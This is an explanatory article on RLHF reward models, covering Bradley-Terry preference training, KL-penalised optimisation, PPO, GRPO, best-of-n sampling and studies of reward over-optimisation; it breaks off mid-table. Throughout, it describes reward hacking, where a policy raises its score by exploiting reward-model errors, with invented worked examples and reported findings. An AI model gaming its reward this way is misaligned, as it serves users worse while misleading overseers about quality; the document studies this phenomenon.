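# Reward models trained on human preferences, and what happens when they are over-optimised

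## What is a reward model, and how can training on its score go wrong?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses. They then use its score to train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which a system produces an output, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that received high rewards. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, and it is still a standard stage in training chatbots.

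Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every output. For some tasks a short program can supply it, for example by checking who won a game of chess or whether a sum comes to 42. No one can write the formula for a good condolence letter, or for an explanation of compound interest that suits the person who asked. People can more or less recognise a good answer when they read one, but training produces far more responses than they could grade, and because the language model keeps changing, grades for last week's responses don't cover this week's. A reward model therefore scores responses in place of human graders. Its score is only an estimate of theirs, and a language model optimised hard enough to raise that score can get worse by the graders' own standard.

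### From pretrained model to reinforcement learning

RLHF begins with a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. It can continue almost any passage but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and most later pipelines follow the same order of steps.

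OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which of any two responses the contractors would rank higher. The last step, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm used the score to adjust the language model.

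Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct response. Developers need an assumption to turn these comparisons into scores. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

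The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. So the pipeline can bring large gains, even though over-optimisation is a flaw in it.

Most of the comparisons in the InstructGPT data involved responses from models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and some came from models that had also been through reinforcement learning. The reward model therefore learned mainly from text written before reinforcement learning, but was then used to score text written after it.

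The language model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The *reference policy* is the same model before reinforcement learning. The reward model's score is the *proxy reward*, an estimate of the response's true quality.

### What the training maximises

If developers maximised only the average proxy reward, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because average reward gives no credit for variety. If the reward is imperfect, the top-scoring response may also be one that the reward model has badly misjudged.

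Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They measure the movement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt *x* and responses *y*, with π for the policy,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Computing the divergence involves sampling responses from the policy, dividing each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is measured in nats. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is 0. If the policy always gives the same response, and that response had a 2% chance under the reference policy, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats.

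The training objective is then expected reward minus β times the divergence, averaged over prompts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *r* is the proxy reward, and β is a positive number, chosen by the developer, that sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

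This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy, π\*, multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by *Z*(*x*), the sum of those products over all responses, so that the new probabilities add up to one. The objective can be rearranged as β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π\*.

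Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. A smaller β makes the score count as stronger evidence. If one response scores a point higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The multiplier is the same even if the extra point comes from an error in the reward model.

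### PPO, GRPO and best-of-n

Nobody can calculate that solution directly for a real language model, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response, so training algorithms approach it by sampling. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested on simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF, the policy writes a batch of responses, and PPO compares their reward with the reward that a second network, the value function, had predicted. The difference is the *advantage*. PPO raises the probability of choices with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, but it removes the incentive to go further once the ratio of new to old probability reaches a limit, typically 1.2 for increases and 0.8 for decreases.

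That clipping keeps a single batch from ruining the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. Clipping restrains each update's movement away from the most recent policy, whereas the KL penalty grows with the total distance from the reference policy, which can become large over many small updates.

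Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses no value function. This saves a good deal of memory because, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, the value function is typically a network as large as the policy. GRPO instead draws a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6 give advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

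If every response in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the rewards provide no training signal, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. This happens easily with pass-or-fail rewards, such as whether a proof passes a checker. A reward model seldom gives exact ties, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages as large in a group whose scores differ by hundredths as in one whose scores differ by whole points. Small errors in the score can then affect the policy as much as large differences would.

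A reward model can also improve answers without any further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws *n* responses from an unchanged model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Each answer costs *n* times as much to produce. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute how far this selection moves the output from the reference policy with the formula

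$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{bon}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 0.64 nats for the best of 4 and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. Once *n* is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7.

### An example with three responses

A small example, adapted from one by Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows how a higher score can go with a worse policy. The numbers are invented. A language model can answer a certain prompt in only three ways:

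| Response | Reference probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: A is good (true quality 0.9), B is mediocre (0.6), and C is poor (0.4). The reward model ranks A and B correctly, but it overrates some feature of C, perhaps a confident tone. Before training, the reference policy produces A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time, so expected true quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4, or about 0.74.

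Now apply the solution with β = 0.1. The multipliers are exp(7) ≈ 1,097 for A, exp(5) ≈ 148 for B and exp(10) ≈ 22,026 for C. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 537.4, 72.7 and 440.5, which sum to 1,050.6. Dividing each by that sum gives new probabilities of 0.511, 0.069 and 0.419. Expected proxy reward is therefore 0.511 × 0.7 + 0.069 × 0.5 + 0.419 × 1.0 = 0.81, and expected true quality is 0.511 × 0.9 + 0.069 × 0.6 + 0.419 × 0.4 = 0.67. The same steps for other values of β give this table:

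| β | Probability of A | of B | of C | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 3.50 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

With a large β, probability mostly shifts from B to A, and the reward model ranks those two correctly. C also gains, but it starts at only 2%. As β falls, the exponential magnifies C's lead in score until it outweighs C's rarity, and below a β of about 0.094 C becomes the most likely answer. True quality peaks at roughly 0.77 when β is near 0.25, then declines as β falls further. The proxy reward rises in every row, so an engineer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

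Best-of-n sampling follows the same pattern. Expected true quality rises to 0.84 with four draws, which usually include an A and rarely a C. It drops to 0.76 with sixteen draws and to 0.54 with sixty-four, which include at least one C almost three-quarters of the time.

### Over-optimisation and its neighbours

Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. In the table it has already begun at β = 0.2, even though the policy there is still better than it was before training. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in real language models, using a stronger reward model in place of human judges. A related term, *reward hacking*, refers to the behaviour of earning a high score through an error in the reward instead of by doing the task better, as the policy does whenever it answers with C.

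Gao and colleagues connect the effect with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the example, proxy reward is a reasonable measure of true quality across the reference policy's responses, with a correlation of 0.67. Across the responses of the policy at β = 0.05, the correlation is −0.99, even though the reward model is unchanged.

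That is also why over-optimisation differs from overfitting, a distinction Lambert draws in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook. An overfitted model has learned the quirks of its training examples and does badly on fresh examples of the same kind, so a test on held-out data reveals the problem. The reward model in the example would pass such a test. It picks the better of two different responses from the reference policy 92% of the time, because it errs only on pairs that include C. But on such pairs from the policy at β = 0.05, it picks the worse response more than 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that good prediction on the original responses does not guarantee good results on the responses an optimised policy later produces. Over-optimisation can also occur without new prompts, with quality falling on the same prompts that the developers used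 in training.

Bugs in hand-written rewards are a closer comparison. A programmer who rewards a game-playing agent for points may find that it collects them without playing the game. But the programmer can read the rule, find the fault and fix it. A reward model has no faulty line to correct, because its scores come from a network that developers have fitted to a limited sample of people's choices, and nearly all of those scores will be off by some amount. Developers have returned to hand-written rewards in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, but Liu and colleagues observe that those checks capture a narrow kind of quality and leave out things like helpfulness and tone.

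Lambert concludes that over-optimisation is unavoidable in RLHF, because a learned reward is softer than the rewards of traditional reinforcement learning, which programmers intend as a full account of the task. This conclusion seems a little too strong. In the example, any β above about 0.25 gives a policy that beats the reference and has not passed the peak, so even a reward model with a serious flaw is usable up to a point. But in a real training run nobody has the last column of the table, so finding the peak requires fresh human judgements or a substitute for them.

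## How is a reward model trained from annotators' comparisons?

A reward model outputs grades, but it usually learns from comparisons, in which annotators read two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Absolute grades are hard to give consistently, since one person's 7 out of 10 is another person's 5, and the same person may grade more harshly at the end of a long shift. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons mainly for this reason. They also found that comparisons worked much better than exact scores on simulated robots even without human inconsistency, when a program that knew the true reward supplied the labels. This was probably because the size of the rewards varied so much from task to task. On Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

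### From robots to written answers

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractor picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare them, usually within five seconds. One network learned to predict these choices, and a second, the policy, trained on its predictions. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a skill nobody had a formula for, with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

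Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text written by GPT-2. Annotators read a passage and picked the best of four continuations. Offering several continuations per passage made better use of their reading time. About 5,000 choices were enough to make the continuations more cheerful or more descriptive. For summaries, the team collected 60,000 choices.

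People also disagreed more about written answers. With four options, random guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired annotators 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% of the time on summaries.

In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method to almost any request a customer might type. OpenAI's contractors wrote the earliest prompts because few people were sending instructions to GPT-3. Later prompts came mostly from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT on a web page. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer, and tested its models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training.

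The reward model can learn from a comparison only if the candidate responses differ enough. For Llama 2, its 2023 language model, Meta generated the two responses using different versions of the model and different randomness settings, according to *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024). Christiano and colleagues had earlier trained three reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random.

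OpenAI split each of its contractors' rankings of four to nine responses into pairs. For example, ranking four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst gives six pairs: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. A ranking of *K* responses gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI's roughly 33,000 rankings therefore contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

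Pairs from the same ranking reuse the same responses. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because a response from a ranking of nine appeared in eight separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking in the same update, which also took less computation because the network had to read each response only once.

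The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and those in a second group, hired to check the results, agreed 77.3%of the time. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each, so the dataset seldom shows which choices other people would have disputed.

### A language model with a single output

Nearly all reward models are language models with a different last layer. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used turns the text up to each token into a list of 1,280 numbers. Its output layer converts that list into 50,257 scores, one for each token that could come next. To build a reward model, developers remove the output layer and substitute 1,280 weights. The network reads the prompt and the response, multiplies each number in the final list by its weight, and adds up the results:

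$$r(x,y)=w_1h_1(x,y)+w_2h_2(x,y)+\dots+w_{1280}h_{1280}(x,y)$$

Here the *h*'s are the numbers the network computes at the last token, the first point at which it has processed the whole response. The weights *w* start out random, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network. Several thousand comparisons can be enough because the network has already learned a great deal about language and the world from its earlier training.

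OpenAI began with a supervised fine-tuned model of 6 billion parameters, having found that training could be unstable at 175 billion. The basic design is still in use, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes the same replacement of the output layer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) criticise this design for producing one fixed score with no indication of uncertainty. A response that would divide annotators can get the same score as one they would all find moderately good.

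### Deriving the loss

Training needs a way to turn a choice into a correction. The Bradley-Terry model supplies it by assigning a probability to each possible choice. If a prompt has responses A and B, then

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

where A ≻ B means that the annotator prefers A. Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by *e* to the power *r*(A) gives the second. The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

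Developers then look for the network parameters that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Multiplying together thousands of probabilities is awkward, so they add up the logarithms instead, and they reverse the sign to get a quantity to minimise. The loss for one comparison is

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the reward model gives a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69 that the annotator chooses A and 0.31 that the annotator chooses B. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the annotator chooses A, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the annotator chooses B.

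The loss pushes the two scores apart or together with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the option the annotator rejected, so an unexpected choice causes a larger correction. In the example, a vote for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.31, and a vote for B narrows it with a strength of 0.69. If 69% of annotators choose A, these pushes balance and, with enough votes, the gap settles at 0.8. If 90% chose A, it would settle at the logarithm of 9, or 2.2.

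If everyone chose A, the gap between the two scores would keep growing during training, because a wider gap would always lower the loss a little more. Developers limit this problem by stopping early, most commonly after a single pass through the data, according to Lambert. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so their model could never predict any choice with more than 95% confidence.

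### Scores have no fixed zero

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If a developer adds 100 to every score, A gets 101.2 and B gets 100.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probabilities and losses don't change. The comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies, and a score of 1.2 on its own doesn't indicate whether an answer is good or bad.

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. If we added 5 to the score of every answer about tax and subtracted 3 from the score of every answer about poetry, the scores would fit the data equally well. So a score of 2 for a tax answer and 1 for a poetry answer doesn't show that the tax answer is better. Nor does a higher score from one reward model than from another show that the first model rates the answer more favourably. Researchers can instead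 compare two reward models by how they rank the same responses, or by how well their probabilities match people's choices.

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt mostly doesn't affect reinforcement learning. The constant cancels out in the exact solution to the training objective, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean score. In PPO, however, a large constant would give the value function more to learn, so OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the contractors' own written answers had an average score of zero. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the scores to have a variance of one. Unlike a shift, rescaling changes the gaps between scores, so it changes how strongly a given KL penalty limits the policy's movement away from the original model.

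### What a choice leaves out

A vote for response A over response B looks the same in the data whether A was slightly better or B was dangerous nonsense. The reward model can recover some of the difference because people will vote more consistently against dangerous nonsense. But when each pair has only one label, the model has to infer that consistency from votes on similar pairs.

Developers can ask annotators how strongly they feel. Meta offered four answers for Llama 2, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure", and added a margin to the loss:

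$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})-m\big)$$

If *m* were 3, as it might be for a clear preference, the gap of 0.8 in the example would produce a loss of 2.31 instead of 0.37, and training would keep widening the gap. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank with scale, and Lambert reports that most developers still reduce such ratings to a binary choice.

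Researchers often discard ties too. *ResponseRank* (2025) ran experiments on MultiPref, a public dataset with four people's judgements on each comparison. About 26% of the judgements were ties, and the researchers left them out of both training and testing. A reward model trained this way gets no direct evidence that two answers are equally good.

An annotator's choice also doesn't record the reason for it. The statisticians' survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer, more polite and more cautious. A single vote cannot show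 which of these qualities led to the choice. Training a reward model to distinguish between them requires other comparisons, such as short correct answers against long wrong ones.

### When people want different things

Developers usually combine all the annotators' choices without including who made each one in the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a choice but is missing from that input. It could be the annotator's income, the instructions they received, or the day of the week.

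They illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises American students on university applications. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. Suppose, using invented point values, that 80% of users are wealthy and lose one point of benefit from an answer that mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain twenty points. The average benefit is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, so the chatbot should mention the grants. But that answer wins only 20% of comparisons, so training with the Bradley-Terry loss gives it a score 1.4 points below the alternative.

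Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared and there is unlimited data, the reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a term from voting theory for the average share of comparisons a response would win against the others. How much each person gains or loses matters only insofar as it affects which response wins. They also prove that no method, whatever its loss function, can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

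Pooling can still be useful. If the hidden influences affect every response in the same random way, as ordinary slips of attention might, ranking by Borda count gives the same order as ranking by average benefit. A system that gave more weight to strong feelings could also favour a small group with extreme preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge. But Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, because doing so can sometimes get them a better result.

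The team tested pooling on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They also collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired each prompt with one harmful response and one safe one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred it 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging which of two ordinary answers was more helpful. A model trained on both sets preferred the harmful response 25% of the time and judged helpfulness with 68% accuracy.

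They then trained a model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response, so that conflicting labels produce a wide range. Judging responses by the bottom of the range reduced the 25% to 13%, and helpfulness accuracy fell by only two points. This worked even though the training data didn't mark which labels were about harm.

Who the annotators are also matters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, in which a narrow sample produces biased results. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and its customers wrote most of the prompts. Many of those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects this group's preferences, not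 human values in general. Separately, annotators can be wrong about what is good for them.

### What accuracy on held-out pairs shows

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with annotators on pairs held out of training. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split the annotators into five groups, trained on four groups at a time and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of annotators in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than a few people's quirks. But all five groups had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so this is weak evidence that the models would predict the wider public's choices as well.

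OpenAI's reward models, at 72%, may have been close to the highest accuracy possible. The annotators agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and no model can predict every choice when people disagree. If the same rate of agreement held on the test pairs, the best possible accuracy would be between 73% and 84%. It would be 73% if people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if every pair divided them to the same degree.

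Even at that limit, accuracy is a poor measure of how well the reward model scores responses that are rare before reinforcement learning makes them common. Suppose that one response in a thousand has some unusual feature, and the reward model gets every comparison involving it wrong. About 0.2% of pairs contain such a response, so accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. The margin of error on OpenAI's 72.4% accuracy was 0.4 points, which is large enough to hide that drop.

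Christiano and colleagues saw a reward model fail on unfamiliar behaviour in the game of Pong. When they collected labels only at the start of training, the clips came from a policy that could barely play, and the reward model captured just part of the task. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless, repetitive rallies.

How good a reward model appears can also depend on the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared many public reward models on several benchmarks. Two of them, both built on Google's Gemma 2 language model, scored 94.4% and 93.8% on RewardBench, a widely used test, but 53.4% and 69.5% on RMB, which covers a broader range of everyday tasks. Across the models, raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably improve results elsewhere.

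### How developers build preference data now

The loss function used to train reward models has changed less than the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI trained their reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Their main model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier public model, which had 70 billion. They attribute the gain to their data. They collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and filtered them down to 26 million.

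Human annotators supplied the original labels for fewer than 1.1 million of those 40 million pairs (under 3%). Language models and other automatic methods labelled the rest. These figures cover public data, and companies seldom reveal what is in their own. The sources of human labels also vary. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent benchmarks that rely on one person's choice, a majority vote, the number of upvotes on social media, or people and AI working together.

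AI labels are cheap, but they don't always match human ones. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* used a judge, a language model instructed to grade responses, to relabel 155,577 comparisons made by human users. The judge agreed with the users 68% of the time. People also disagree with one another, so this may not be much worse than asking another person. Whether the judge's errors are random matters more. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI's and people's probabilities of preferring a response. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B but the judge picks A 80% of the time, the gap between their scores will settle near 1.4 instead of 0.4, and more labels from the same judge won't correct it.

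Popular datasets show signs of such errors. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several of them with an independent reward model, which quite often rated the rejected response higher. This happened with both GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback and human ratings in another dataset. The independent reward model could have been wrong. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that their reward models improved when they reversed the labels on pairs they had filtered out and added those pairs back to the training data, which suggests that many of the original labels were probably backwards.

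Their experiments also show how much the quality of human work matters. Adding data checked by language models raised a basic reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while adding data checked by people raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. People who also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and AI assistants improved it by 3.2. To limit cost, the experiments used judge models that were not the strongest available, so stronger ones might narrow the difference between model-checked and human-checked data.

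The leading laboratories still pay for human comparisons and treat the data as a competitive advantage, although Lambert reports that academic studies have found AI-labelled preferences work about as well. He says a typical smaller contract costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a new batch of comparisons every week. Buyers often discard much of the early data while they and the annotators work out what the instructions should say.

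## How does true quality change as the score is pushed up?

Measuring how true quality rises and falls requires a standard that was not used in training. Researchers first relied on new human judgements, but these were too expensive, so they later used other reward models.

### Measurements on human preferences

OpenAI saw this rise and fall in quality when it trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained several policies on the same reward model. Each had a different KL penalty, so some stayed near the reference policy and others moved far from it. Paid labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written summaries of the same posts.

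Under light optimisation, the labellers liked the summaries better than before. With more optimisation, their approval fell short of the reward model's predictions and then declined. At the strongest optimisation tested, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

One policy had moved about 250 nats from the reference policy, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the two policies that OpenAI used for its main results. Its summary of a Reddit user's complaint about a replacement at work who watched Netflix all day began, "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of posts about gymnastics and a broken fridge used many of the same words. The researchers note that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

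Fixed formulas can be over-optimised too. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling, with up to 2,048 draws, to pick the summaries that scored highest on ROUGE. This older formula counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner than it did with the reward models, and at a much lower level, so the reward models were better targets than ROUGE, though still flawed.

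Tests like this are slow because every point on the curve needs a new batch of human comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a faster check devised at Anthropic. The researchers split about 140,000 comparisons of chatbot responses in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy on the first model's score and used the second model only to monitor it. A real improvement should raise both scores. If only the first goes up, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the first model.

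The two scores stayed close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second. Bai and colleagues repeated the test with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation. Policies trained on the smaller reward models eventually scored badly on the largest one.

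This test can miss errors because both reward models learned from the same pool of annotators. A mistake common to both halves of the data would raise both scores and leave no gap. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. A gap also doesn't prove that quality is falling, since the second score may still be rising, only more slowly.

Annotators chatted with versions of the model saved at different points in training, and their choices showed a smaller improvement than the reward model had predicted. Over-optimisation explains only part of this shortfall. A significant part arose because the prediction was based on single replies to existing conversations, whereas the annotators held new conversations that the models under test had helped to write.

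Bai and colleagues also noticed a pattern that later work relies on: for much of training, the proxy reward rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. To see why, suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and training shifts it to 55% and 45%. The KL divergence is 0.005 nats. If training shifts it twice as far, to 60% and 40%, the divergence is four times as large, at 0.020 nats, but the gain in average reward only doubles, because it is proportional to how much probability has moved. So the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence, at least while the policy is still near its starting point.

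### A reward model in place of the annotators

Mapping the whole curve takes accurate measurements of true quality at many points, for many reward models. To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao and colleagues defined true quality as the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the *gold reward*.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, choosing the one it scored higher in each pair. Gao and colleagues set aside 10% of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model as they went. The gold score never influenced the policy directly. Nearly all the PPO runs omitted the KL penalty, so the policy was not penalised for moving away from its starting point.

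They shifted the scores so that the starting policy had an average of zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-n and the second is for reinforcement learning. α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method and each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the β that sets the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how much quality the policy gains per unit of distance, and β measures how quickly that gain shrinks.

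For best-of-n, the curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero:

$$d^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}^{*}=\frac{\alpha^{2}}{4\beta^{2}},\qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d^{*})=\frac{\alpha^{2}}{4\beta}$$

(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is then at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, and the gain there is 1. To find how many samples this takes, solve log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* = 4, which gives an *n* of about 150. Other values of *n* give:

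| Samples drawn (*n*) | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.92 |
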